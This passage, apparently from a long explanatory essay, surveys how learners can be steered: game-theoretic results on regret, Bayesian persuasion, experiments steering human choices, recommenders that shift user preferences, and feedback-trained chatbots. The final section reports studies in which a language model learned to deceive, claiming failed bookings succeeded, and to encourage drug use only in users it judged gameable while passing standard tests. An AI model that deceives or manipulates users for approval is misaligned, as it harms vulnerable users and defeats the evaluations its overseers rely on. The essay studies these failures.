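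This can't happen in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because any no-regret learner then holds the steerer to the Stackelberg value in the long run. In matching pennies that value is 0, so a no-regret learner would have ended the 0.99 a round that Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper was winning. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that a steerer can still collect a surplus by exploiting the learner's specific update rule. But the surplus grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average per round shrinks toward zero.

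### Checking each action separately

*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. It groups the rounds by the action the learner played and adds up how much more the learner could have earned by switching to one other action throughout each group. In the example, the learner played Right in 490 rounds, and the steerer played Bottom in all of them. Middle would have earned 1 in each. The learner's swap regret is therefore 490, or 0.49 a round, although its ordinary regret is zero.

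Deng and colleagues proved that a steerer's long-run average payoff can't exceed the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret per round goes to zero. The steerer's moves in the rounds where the learner played Right average out to some mixture. If the learner has no swap regret, Right must be a best response to that mixture, or very nearly. So the steerer earned no more in those rounds than it would have by committing to the mixture, and the Stackelberg value is the most any commitment can earn. The same argument covers the rounds in which the learner played Left or Middle.

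As Hartline explains, a no-swap-regret learner escapes the trap because it keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it switches to Right, it starts collecting new evidence from the rounds in which it plays Right. Middle looks better almost immediately because its old deficit of 500 isn't counted in that record.

Such learners are not hard to build, since a known method converts any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. A learner with only two actions doesn't need the conversion. Its only possible swaps are always playing the first action, always playing the second, or exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so it can't be large if neither of those is.

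The protection can be slow to arrive, though, and a learner is easiest to exploit when it has little at stake and the steerer has a lot. In one of Hartline's examples, the steerer earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns ε if it answers Up with Right, and nothing otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because any use of Up makes Right the learner's better choice. But if ε is 0.01, a learner with swap regret of only 0.005 a round could be playing Left every round while the steerer plays Up in half of them and earns 0.5 a round.

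The theorem also leaves out some situations. Lin and Chen point out that a steerer can sometimes beat the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner that has private information, such as a bidder who alone knows how much it values an item. Hartline adds that games where players move in sequence also require stronger guarantees.

### What the steerer has to know

In all of these results, the steerer knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) dropped that assumption in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the steerer uses, there is a no-regret learner that keeps the steerer's payoff below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. This holds even if the steerer knows it is playing one of these two games.

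A learner can protect itself by hiding its payoffs. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes how a learner can follow an ordinary no-swap-regret rule most of the time but punish the steerer when it plays strategies close to its best commitment. The learner then behaves as though it had different payoffs, which may steer the steerer away from that commitment even if the steerer has received correct advice.

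Zhang and colleagues also found that a steerer knows enough if it has a good estimate of which of its own strategies make each of the learner's actions the best response. It can then commit to a strategy safely inside the region where the learner's best response is the action the steerer wants. Multiplying all the learner's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change these regions, and neither does adding an amount that depends only on what the steerer does. The two earlier games, in which identical shaping helped one learner and harmed the other, differed only by such an added amount. A steerer can therefore find out everything it needs to steer a learner without finding out whether the steering harms that learner.

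Simple learners reveal this information through their behaviour. Suppose a learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have done better against the steerer's last move. Each shift shows which action was better for the learner against that move, so the steerer can find the point where the learner is indifferent between them by repeatedly halving the range where it might lie. Zhang and colleagues proved that a steerer can reach the Stackelberg value this way when it also has two actions. They gave a similar method for learners that use a common type of gradient update with known step sizes.

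Long memory can help or hurt a learner, depending on what the steerer knows. In Deng and colleagues' game, the steerer knew the payoffs and exploited the learner's old totals. When the steerer doesn't know the payoffs, slow forgetting makes steering harder. According to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), approximating the Stackelberg value against mean-based learners that forget slowly can take exponentially many rounds.

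Even with full knowledge, finding the best plan can be very hard. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In the games used for the proof, the steerer first builds up the learner's total for some action, then collects its reward while that total runs down. Other actions cut off the reward if the steerer builds up an incompatible pair, so finding the best plan requires finding the largest compatible set, which is known to be hard. This should give a learner little comfort, because the theorem concerns the worst case in specially built games, and the two-phase plan that earned 980 required hardly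 any calculation.

### Steering a belief with true evidence

A learner can also update its beliefs perfectly and still do what a steerer wants. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes persuasion, which influences behaviour by providing information, from changing incentives through payments or threats. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible chooses what to investigate, but must by law report the full result honestly. The judge knows exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

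With no evidence the judge acquits everyone, and with complete evidence she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicated | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

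The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent. Her average belief that a defendant is guilty is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as Bayes' rule requires. The prosecutor can't do better, because beliefs must average 0.3 and a conviction requires at least 0.5. The judge can therefore convict in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases, and only if she is certain of innocence in all the others.

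The judge gains nothing from this evidence. She gives the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had ignored it and acquitted everyone. She has no swap regret either, because acquitting the 60 implicated defendants would have been right as often as convicting them.

A stricter judge is better protected. If she convicted only at 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get convictions in a third of cases, and about 3 in every 100 defendants would be wrongly convicted. But a judge who really thinks 50% is enough would have to stick to the stricter rule and acquit when the evidence put guilt at 80%. A judge might also be strict because she hates convicting the innocent. Robertson found that a prosecutor still benefits from persuasion even when this aversion is extreme, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate it.

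As in games, a steerer's plan can fail because the steerer knows too little. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty and has seen only that the court convicts 40% of them. If the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%, the true share could be anything from 20% to nearly 70%. Suppose it is 20%, but the prosecutor uses the investigation designed for a share of 30%. A defendant implicated by that investigation is only 37% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts nobody.

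Lin and Chen replace the calculating judge with one who learns from experience how to respond to each kind of evidence. If she has no swap regret for any kind of evidence, the prosecutor's long-run conviction rate can't exceed the Stackelberg value, which is the same 60%. Lin and Chen also found a persuasion problem in which the sender does significantly better than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner.

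### Is "not exploitable" a good test of influence?

Influence can harm the learner or others even when the steerer gets no more than the Stackelberg value, so a test of acceptable influence based on that value would only limit the steerer's gains. The prosecutor passes this test while convicting 30 innocent people.

The Stackelberg value may also depend on a threat. In chicken, Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper earned 2.98, just under the Stackelberg value of 3. The learner earned 1.01 and had almost no regret, since swerving is the best response to a driver who always goes straight. By this standard nobody exploited the learner, even though it swerved to avoid a crash.

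Keeping regret low can also rule out beneficial cooperation. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma earns a player 1 less in that round than defecting would, so a learner's regret per round is the share of rounds in which it cooperates. A learner that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player earns 3 a round and has a regret of 1. The learner that earned 0.10 had a regret of between 0.9 and 1. Regret is about as high in the best partnership in the game as in nearly the worst exploitation, because it is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed and leaves out the retaliation that defecting would have provoked. A no-regret learner would end up defecting against both opponents.

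One could fix this by treating whole strategies, such as tit-for-tat, as the actions. The calculation would then account for retaliation, but the Stackelberg value would rise from 1 to 3.67, the payoff that an extortioner can approach. So an extortioner that left the learner with barely more than 1 would pass the test.

Finally, someone has to know the learner's payoffs. Hartline describes a way to estimate the swap regret of a seller's pricing algorithm from market data, without seeing its code. If the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs, the method assumes whichever costs make the regret smallest. In one simulation, algorithms that had settled on inflated prices passed the audit because their prices looked competitive for a seller with higher costs.

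All of these theorems assume that payoffs stay fixed while the algorithms learn, but a feed that gives Alice a taste for sports changes her payoffs. The hours she then spends on sports clips may involve no regret when measured by her new taste.

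## Do the same methods work on people?

Shapers such as M-FOS and DUOS practise on many simulated learners before they can steer a new one. People are too slow and too expensive for that much practice. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) therefore trained a steerer against an imitation of a person, then tested it on real people.

They began with records of people doing a simple task with no steerer present. They fitted a small neural network to these records to predict each person's next choice from that person's earlier choices and rewards. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a running summary of the past from one trial to the next. Its fixed weights stand in for the person's update rule, and the running summary for the learner state.

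Next they froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, which controlled what the simulated person experienced. The adversary earned reward when the simulated person behaved as the researchers wanted. Finally, real people took the simulated person's place. The first network now only kept a running summary of each person's choices and their results, which the adversary used to determine what happened next.

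### Equal rewards, unequal choices

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the first task for a competition between researchers. A person chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. Each choice produces either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, the steerer decides whether to put a reward on the left square, the right square, both or neither. The person sees only what was on the square they chose. One square is the target. The steerer tries to get the person to choose the target as often as possible, but must put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session.

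Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their network to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated person had chosen it 76.4% of the time.

The adversary did this by assigning rewards to the other square when people were unlikely to choose it, which Dezfouli and colleagues call "burning" them. If someone chooses the target nine times in ten, a reward on the other square has a one in ten chance of being found. If the adversary assigned all 25 of that square's rewards at such times, the person would find about two or three.

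To get people to that point, the adversary began by rewarding the target every time. It then rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later and hardly changed people's choices. If someone chose the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tended to go back to the target on the trial after they tried the other square and found nothing. The adversary exploited this by putting a reward on the other square for that trial.

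Nothing in this procedure was false. The adversary fixed the rewards before each choice, people received whatever was on the square they picked, and both squares carried the same number of rewards. A check for faked results or unequal rewards would have found neither. The adversary steered people by timing the rewards according to its prediction of what each person was about to do.

### How good does the model of the person have to be?

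A steerer that models the learner wrongly can lose nearly all its influence. Dan and Loewenstein simulated a Q-learner, a standard program that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. An adaptive schedule designed for that program drew 70% of its choices to the target, but a schedule designed for a different model of choice drew only 52%. Dezfouli and colleagues found the same with their adversaries. The one trained on human data drew just 55.2% of a Q-learner's choices to the target, and one trained on Q-learners drew 58.1% of the simulated person's choices.

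A steerer can also work without a fitted model. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe a hand-written rule that two of them entered in the competition. The rule places rewards on the target square in a regular pattern, lengthens the gaps between them while the person keeps choosing the target, and stops the pattern when the person tries the other square. It places most of the other square's rewards when the person seems committed to the target and is therefore unlikely to find them. People chose the target 69.8% of the time. According to *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post by one of the designers, the idea came from colleagues who tried earlier schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic.

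The two accounts of the competition differ on which approach won. The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that quantitative models shaped choices most successfully. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared all the entries, fixed and adaptive, and ranked their own rule first. Their rule and Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary both reached about 70%, so steering choices well on a task this simple evidently doesn't require machine learning.

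Regret also reveals little about the effect of steering in the competition data. Always choosing any one square earns exactly 25 rewards, so a person's regret is 25 minus what they earned. Under the hand-written rule, people who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, and everyone else earned 24.6. The more one-sided group therefore had an average regret of only 0.4 over the whole session, or 0.004 a trial. A person who tossed a coin on every trial would also have averaged 25, because coin tosses are unpredictable. The steering looks harmless compared with either baseline, but harmful compared with the 28 rewards that less biased people earned.

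### Mistakes and trust

The second experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press the space bar for nine in ten of them and hold back for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it never saw how anyone responded. It spread the shapes that required holding back through the session but placed more of them towards the end, when people are more likely to press by mistake. The 139 people who faced its ordering made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people given a random order. This is weaker evidence that an adversary can steer what people learn, since the extra errors may reflect tiredness or a habit of pressing.

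The third experiment was a ten-round trust game in which people played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units and sent any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their network to data from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a large repayment, so a trustee could encourage future investment by giving money back.

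The researchers trained two adversaries that differed only in their reward. The selfish one's reward was the amount it kept, and 209 people played against it. The fair one lost reward in proportion to the final gap between the two players' totals, and 155 people played against it. The selfish adversary earned significantly more than either the fair one or the random trustee, and the fair one left a significantly smaller gap than either of the other two.

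Both adversaries began by building trust. The selfish one repaid generously at first, up to 75% when someone had invested very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair one needed people to invest enough for it to equalize the payoffs. If a person invests 10 of their 20 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both with 20. If the person invests only 4, they still hold 16 while the trustee receives 12, so no repayment can make the round equal. The fair adversary therefore made large early repayments to raise investment, after which it could share the proceeds.

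### Responding perfectly and still being steered

In the choice task, people missed rewards that they could have found. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, showed that a machine can also steer people who make no such mistake. Each participant moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number chosen by the machine, m, which the participant never saw. The two costs were:

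Person: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

Machine: m²/2 + h² − hm

The machine's cost is lowest when h and m are both 0. It can set m itself, but it needs the person to choose h = 0. Three experiments, with 20 different people in each, tried different ways for the machine to adapt. The theory predicts these outcomes, with costs calculated from the formulas:

| What the machine does | Predicted h and m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
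|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person's position | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates how the person responds to it and plays its best reply | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts how strongly it responds to the person | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The first experiment covered the first two rows. As the machine adapted faster, people's positions shifted from the first prediction to the second, which benefited them. The second experiment moved play towards the third row, which helped the person at the machine's expense. This change was statistically clear in how the players responded to each other, but not in their positions.

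In the third experiment, the machine set m = Lh, where L is how far it moves for each unit that the person moves. It tried two nearby values of L in a pair of 20-second trials, compared its own costs and shifted L toward the value with the lower cost. It never estimated the person's cost. The best value is 5/11, because it keeps the person at 0. When h and m are close to 0, the squares and products in the person's cost hardly matter. Moving the cursor right by a small distance d adds 2d/15 to that cost, and the machine's response subtracts (22/75) × (5/11) × d, which is also 2d/15, so the person can't shorten the bar by moving either way.

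After ten rounds of adjustment, people's positions had moved to the machine's optimum. The machine's costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, although its values of L still differed from the predicted 5/11. Being better at the task would not have helped the participants, because they were already choosing well given how the machine responded. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that a person could resist by reasoning about how the machine adapts, but the machine could then reason one level further. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (Chasnov, 2024), the doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, calls the last result "behavior manipulation". The steered person still does better than against a machine that stays at −0.2, but worse than against one that copies.

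### Steering people in order to help them

People in that game may have adjusted to the machine without learning anything lasting. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to game-based studies of robots and people in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*. They built a robot that accounts for what a person believes about it, and how each new observation will change that belief, when it plans its actions.

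Participants steered a robot arm around four points on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam. The researchers programmed the arm to drift in one direction, which participants had to discover and correct. They first recorded 12 people learning to do this unaided, and fitted a neural network to how these people's beliefs about the arm seemed to change. The researchers couldn't record beliefs directly, so they inferred them by assuming that people act roughly optimally given what they believe. The robot then used this network to plan its movements. Its reward was higher the closer the person's belief was to the truth and the less the robot altered the person's commands. The arm's movement was an equal blend of the person's command and the robot's.

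Ten new people each tried one arm that taught in this way and one that didn't, with the drift in a different direction each time. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them, but they didn't rate their own performance or their understanding of the arm any higher, perhaps because each trial lasted only about a minute. The study measured people while the robot was still blending in its own commands, so it doesn't show how well they would have managed alone afterwards.

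Early on, the robot made the arm drift further than it naturally would, so that people would notice the fault sooner. This distorted feedback brought people closer to the truth, whereas accurate feedback in the choice task left them favouring a square that carried no more rewards than the other. We therefore can't tell whether steering helps just from whether each piece of experience is accurate.

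Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different kind of help in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Their agent learned from recordings of pairs of people, without practising on anyone. In one kitchen, its reward doubled if its human partner delivered the soup. It learned to put a plate on the counter beside the partner, who in one game dropped an onion to pick up the plate and serve. Nobody in the recordings had used this tactic, but the agent pieced it together from things players had done separately, such as putting down a plate picked up by mistake.

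In other kitchens, soup made only from tomatoes earned double, and a second version of the agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes. Hong and colleagues tested their agents with ten people and with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. The agent that modelled its partner's strategy scored highest with people, but all the agents scored about the same with the scripted partner. That agent's advantage must have come from changing what people did.

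Hong and colleagues describe this as improving human play, but the agent's reward determined what counted as an improvement. A player who thinks all soups are worth the same isn't making a mistake by fetching onions. Hong and colleagues call such influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent with the wrong objective would push people towards worse choices just as effectively.

### What a hundred trials can't show

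None of these experiments shows a steerer changing what people value. The people in the choice task wanted rewards throughout and had no earlier attachment to the left or right square. Under the hand-written rule, choosing the target produced a reward more often per try, because so many of the other square's rewards went unseen. Preferring the target was therefore a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence. People changed their beliefs about how to get rewards, but they did not undergo a *preference shift*, which is a change in what someone wants.

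The pattern-based rule may be an exception. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that people valued the regularity itself, beyond the money. But the regular square also seemed to pay better, so the experiment can't distinguish a taste for patterns from ordinary learning about rewards.

The adversary also controlled all the feedback that people received in the task. Steering may be much weaker when someone is forming a political opinion or a taste in music, because they have friends, memories and other sources to draw on and have usually held some view before. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. The estimated average effect of nudges was 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency to publish only successes, while the pattern-based rule had an effect of 1.16. The two figures aren't directly comparable,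 but the difference is a reason not to assume that the laboratory effect would be as large in everyday life.

These sessions lasted minutes, and the studies report no follow-up on whether any effect persisted. A feed can learn from the same person for years, which gives it far more chances both to influence them and to be noticed. Its designers would also find it much harder to simulate a person. Dezfouli and colleagues had data from hundreds of people making the same choice 100 times, and they still warn that their network's predictions may fail in situations unlike those it was fitted to. That warning would apply equally to an auditor who used such a network to test a system.

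The study that came closest to testing influence on values used only simulated people. Tian and colleagues programmed these people's goals to shift with experience, and had a robot get an object into the right tray with as little intervention as possible. Although nobody told the robot to change anyone's mind, it pushed hard early on until the simulated person wanted the right tray, because it then had less correcting to do. A robot that planned as if goals were fixed gave up and followed orders. The simulation shows what a planner will do if goals change the way its programmers assumed, but not whether real people's goals change that way.

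## Why would a recommender system change what its users want?

Like the robot in Tian and colleagues' simulation, a feed that is rewarded for engagement can gain by changing what people want. Some tastes bring in more clicks than others, perhaps because the platform has more to offer a sports fan than a chess player. If what people watch changes what they like, the feed can increase its reward by moving them towards the tastes that bring in more clicks.

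Suppose the feed's reward for each clip equals Alice's taste for it at that moment. Her taste for sports again starts at 0, and each sports clip moves it a tenth of the remaining way to 1. Her taste for cooking stays at 0.5. The first sports clip earns nothing, the second 0.1 and the third 0.19. Over 16 clips, a feed that shows only sports earns 7.85, slightly less than the 8 from showing only cooking. Over 17 clips, sports earns 8.67 and cooking 8.5. Over 100 clips, sports earns 90 and cooking 50, so the policy that earns the most reward is to turn Alice into a sports fan.

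Designers don't have to intend this. They set engagement as the goal, and a program that learns by trial and error will learn that long runs of sports clips eventually increase it once it has tried enough of them. The program doesn't need a concept of taste. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because friends were in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Opinions therefore affect clicks without appearing in the data. Recommendations can also affect opinions, so the system can increase later clicks through what it recommends now.

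Kasirzadeh and Evans call exploiting this route *user tampering*. They simulated it with a Q-learner that recommended political content. The Q-learner consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations matching their new views succeeded more often. The simulation was built so that content could polarise users, so it is evidence that a standard algorithm can learn to exploit this effect, but not that the effect occurs in real people.

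### Rewards that change with the person

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a single fixed reward function. In their 2024 work on influenceable preferences, Carroll and colleagues replaced it with a *dynamic-reward* version, which has five parts:

- the situation, s
- the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
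- the actions, a, that the system can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next s and θ, given the current s, θ and a
- a reward function R_θ for each possible cognitive state

Here θ is the learner state, and the part of the transition rule that governs θ is the update rule. The same action can earn a different reward under each θ, so a designer has to decide whose judgement counts, that of the person before the change or after it. A recommender that learns from clicks settles this by default, because people click on what they want at the time. Its objective is

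R_θ0 (step 0) + R_θ1 (step 1) + R_θ2 (step 2) + …

where θ0, θ1 and θ2 are the person's states at each step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. It sounds respectful, since it always defers to the person's current view, but the system can raise the total by changing θ.

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it makes the person develop differently from the baseline. This is a property of the objective and the setting, so one can establish it by analysis, without examining any particular system's goals.

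Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos. The first one earns the system −100, because Bob judges it by his original preferences. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns 100. If the system stops, his original preferences return. Suppose leaving the original Bob alone earns 0. Showing him a conspiracy video at every step then earns −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. Over two steps the policies tie, so there is no influence incentive. Over three or more, the best policy is to show him a conspiracy video at every step, which earns 800 over ten steps.

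The original Bob would object to this even if he knew he would later come to enjoy the videos. But the numbers alone don't make the influence bad. The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues themselves point out that a different story can make the same mathematics look benign.

### Why changing the horizon doesn't help

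A system's *horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward it counts. Shortening the horizon seems like an easy remedy, since a system that counted only Bob's next reaction would not try to change what he wants. A short horizon also limits what the system can learn. If changing someone's mind takes 50 steps, a system trained ten steps at a time will never carry out the whole plan in training.

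Lengthening the horizon tends to have the opposite effect. Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem about a person who has two possible sets of preferences and switches permanently from the first to the second if the system takes a particular action. Suppose the person judges each step by the preferences they have at the time, and the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy causes the switch, because the system loses reward once by switching the person but gains reward at every later step. If the switch loses 1,000 units of reward and then adds 1 per step, the total gain exceeds the loss after a little over 1,000 steps.

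The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can switch back, but the same reasoning applies to him. It also doesn't guarantee that a real training run would find the best policy. It does mean that no one-off loss of reward, however large, is enough to make changing what users want a bad strategy for a system that optimizes over a long enough period.

A recommender system with a short horizon can still harm its users, for example by showing them clickbait. Suppose the system gets a reward of 2 for showing a sound article to a reader who trusts the site and 3 for showing that reader clickbait. After the clickbait, the reader loses trust, and the reward falls to 1 per step from then on. A system that counts only one step picks clickbait. Over ten steps, opening with clickbait yields 3 + 9 = 12, while showing only sound articles yields 20, so the longer horizon protects the reader here.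 Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Even the ten-step system gains by showing clickbait in the last step, because the loss of trust comes after the last reward it counts. That plan earns 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. So a short horizon leaves out the later losses caused by influence, while a long one gives the system time to benefit from it. A designer would have to know which kinds of influence a system could exert before choosing a horizon, and even then a horizon that prevented one kind might encourage another.

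### Forecasting the shift before release

If the incentive is hard to remove, a platform could at least try to predict how a new recommender would change what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this using records of past behaviour.

A platform can record what people choose but cannot observe their preferences, so Carroll and colleagues assumed a formula that links the two, in which people are more likely to pick the items they like more. They then trained a neural network on records of the lists users saw and the items they picked. The network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over that user's current preferences. The formula turns this distribution into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions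 match the recorded choices.

Testing a new recommender starts with giving the network a real user's history and letting the recommender produce the next list. The network predicts the user's preferences, the formula supplies a simulated choice, and the list and choice are added to the history. Repeating these steps gives a forecast of how the user's preferences would develop if the recommender were released.

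Someone still has to judge whether the forecast is a bad one. Carroll and colleagues didn't try to define bad shifts. They instead named a few "safe shifts" that they were prepared to trust, and measured how far a recommender took people from these. One safe shift is no shift at all, which keeps people at their initial preferences. The other is the shift that would happen if people saw items chosen at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is

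sum over steps of (value of the chosen item to the user as they now are − value of the same item to the user after the safe shift)

A large distance means that people enjoy what they are watching only because the recommender changed them.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could earn more reward by moving users towards those tastes. They trained some recommenders on engagement alone. For others, the reward also included the value of the chosen items under each of the two safe shifts. The table gives total value over a run, averaged across 1,000 simulated users.

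| Recommender | Value to users as they became | Value by their initial preferences | Value by their preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with safe shifts | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with safe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender trained only on engagement earned 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, and it did so by recommending items that users would have disliked if it hadn't changed their preferences. The short-horizon recommender also changed users' preferences, though less. Adding the safe shifts to the long-horizon recommender's reward prevented most of the damage.

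It also cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would probably consider it large. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) presents a 0.61% rise in watch time as a success for a deployed video recommender that learns from its users' reactions by reinforcement learning.

The figures in the table also depend on knowing people's true preferences and how they change. The learned network, which had to estimate these, ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the value of the worst one. It estimated that the long-horizon, engagement-only recommender's items were worth 2.05 to users with the preferences they would have had under a random feed. The true figure was −1.09. A platform could use such a forecast to choose the better of two candidates, but I wouldn't trust it to certify either as harmless.

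Calling the random feed safe is also odd, because it changed users' preferences in the simulation too, in roughly the opposite direction from the engagement-driven recommenders.

### Chatbots that learn whom to please

Chatbots can face the same incentive if they are trained on their users' approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions, with engagement as the goal. Seven of the eight versions tested on the public raised engagement in week-long trials, and the best raised the depth of engagement by 19.4%. Meta took its main reward from the preferences of trained annotators because it found data on user behaviour too noisy. The only user signals it used were predictions of whether someone would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, which helped select training examples.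 Nie and colleagues call reinforcement learning on such signals an open research question.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training and almost always behaved well. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers retrained the first model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

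When every user gave feedback the researchers call "gameable", harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Acting as a therapist, the model encouraged people to take drugs because those people rewarded encouragement. Acting as a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded because users couldn't see the failures and disliked hearing about them.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users gameable, while the rest gave good ratings for good advice. Background notes on each user contained hints, such as that the person was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give everyone else proper advice, even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored no differently from the original. This is unsurprising, because the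 tests contained few of the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

The attempted remedies did not work well. Even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data, the harm in therapy conversations barely decreased, although the model scored better on the standard tests. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

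The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the model learned to identify them and supply it, so this is mostly not a preference shift. A set of conversations about first-time risks, such as whether to try smoking, comes closer to Bob's case because these users were undecided. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users took the risk. They gave better ratings afterwards because the simulation made the experience pleasant. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

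All these conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, which is further evidence that a short horizon gives little protection. Training over up to ten steps was too unstable to make the model any more harmful. That instability may be temporary, since it comes from the training method and not the incentive.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) later found that the result depends on the model and the setting. The researchers adapted three of these environments and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable, and the study measured how much more a model exploited them than the others.

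Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy conversations (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when giving advice on risky behaviour (+0.81) and answering political questions (+0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting one feature at a time. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. The pattern came close to the one in therapy only when the researchers also described the gameable users as vulnerable and removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, and also to be better at noticing from someone's tone that they want approval.

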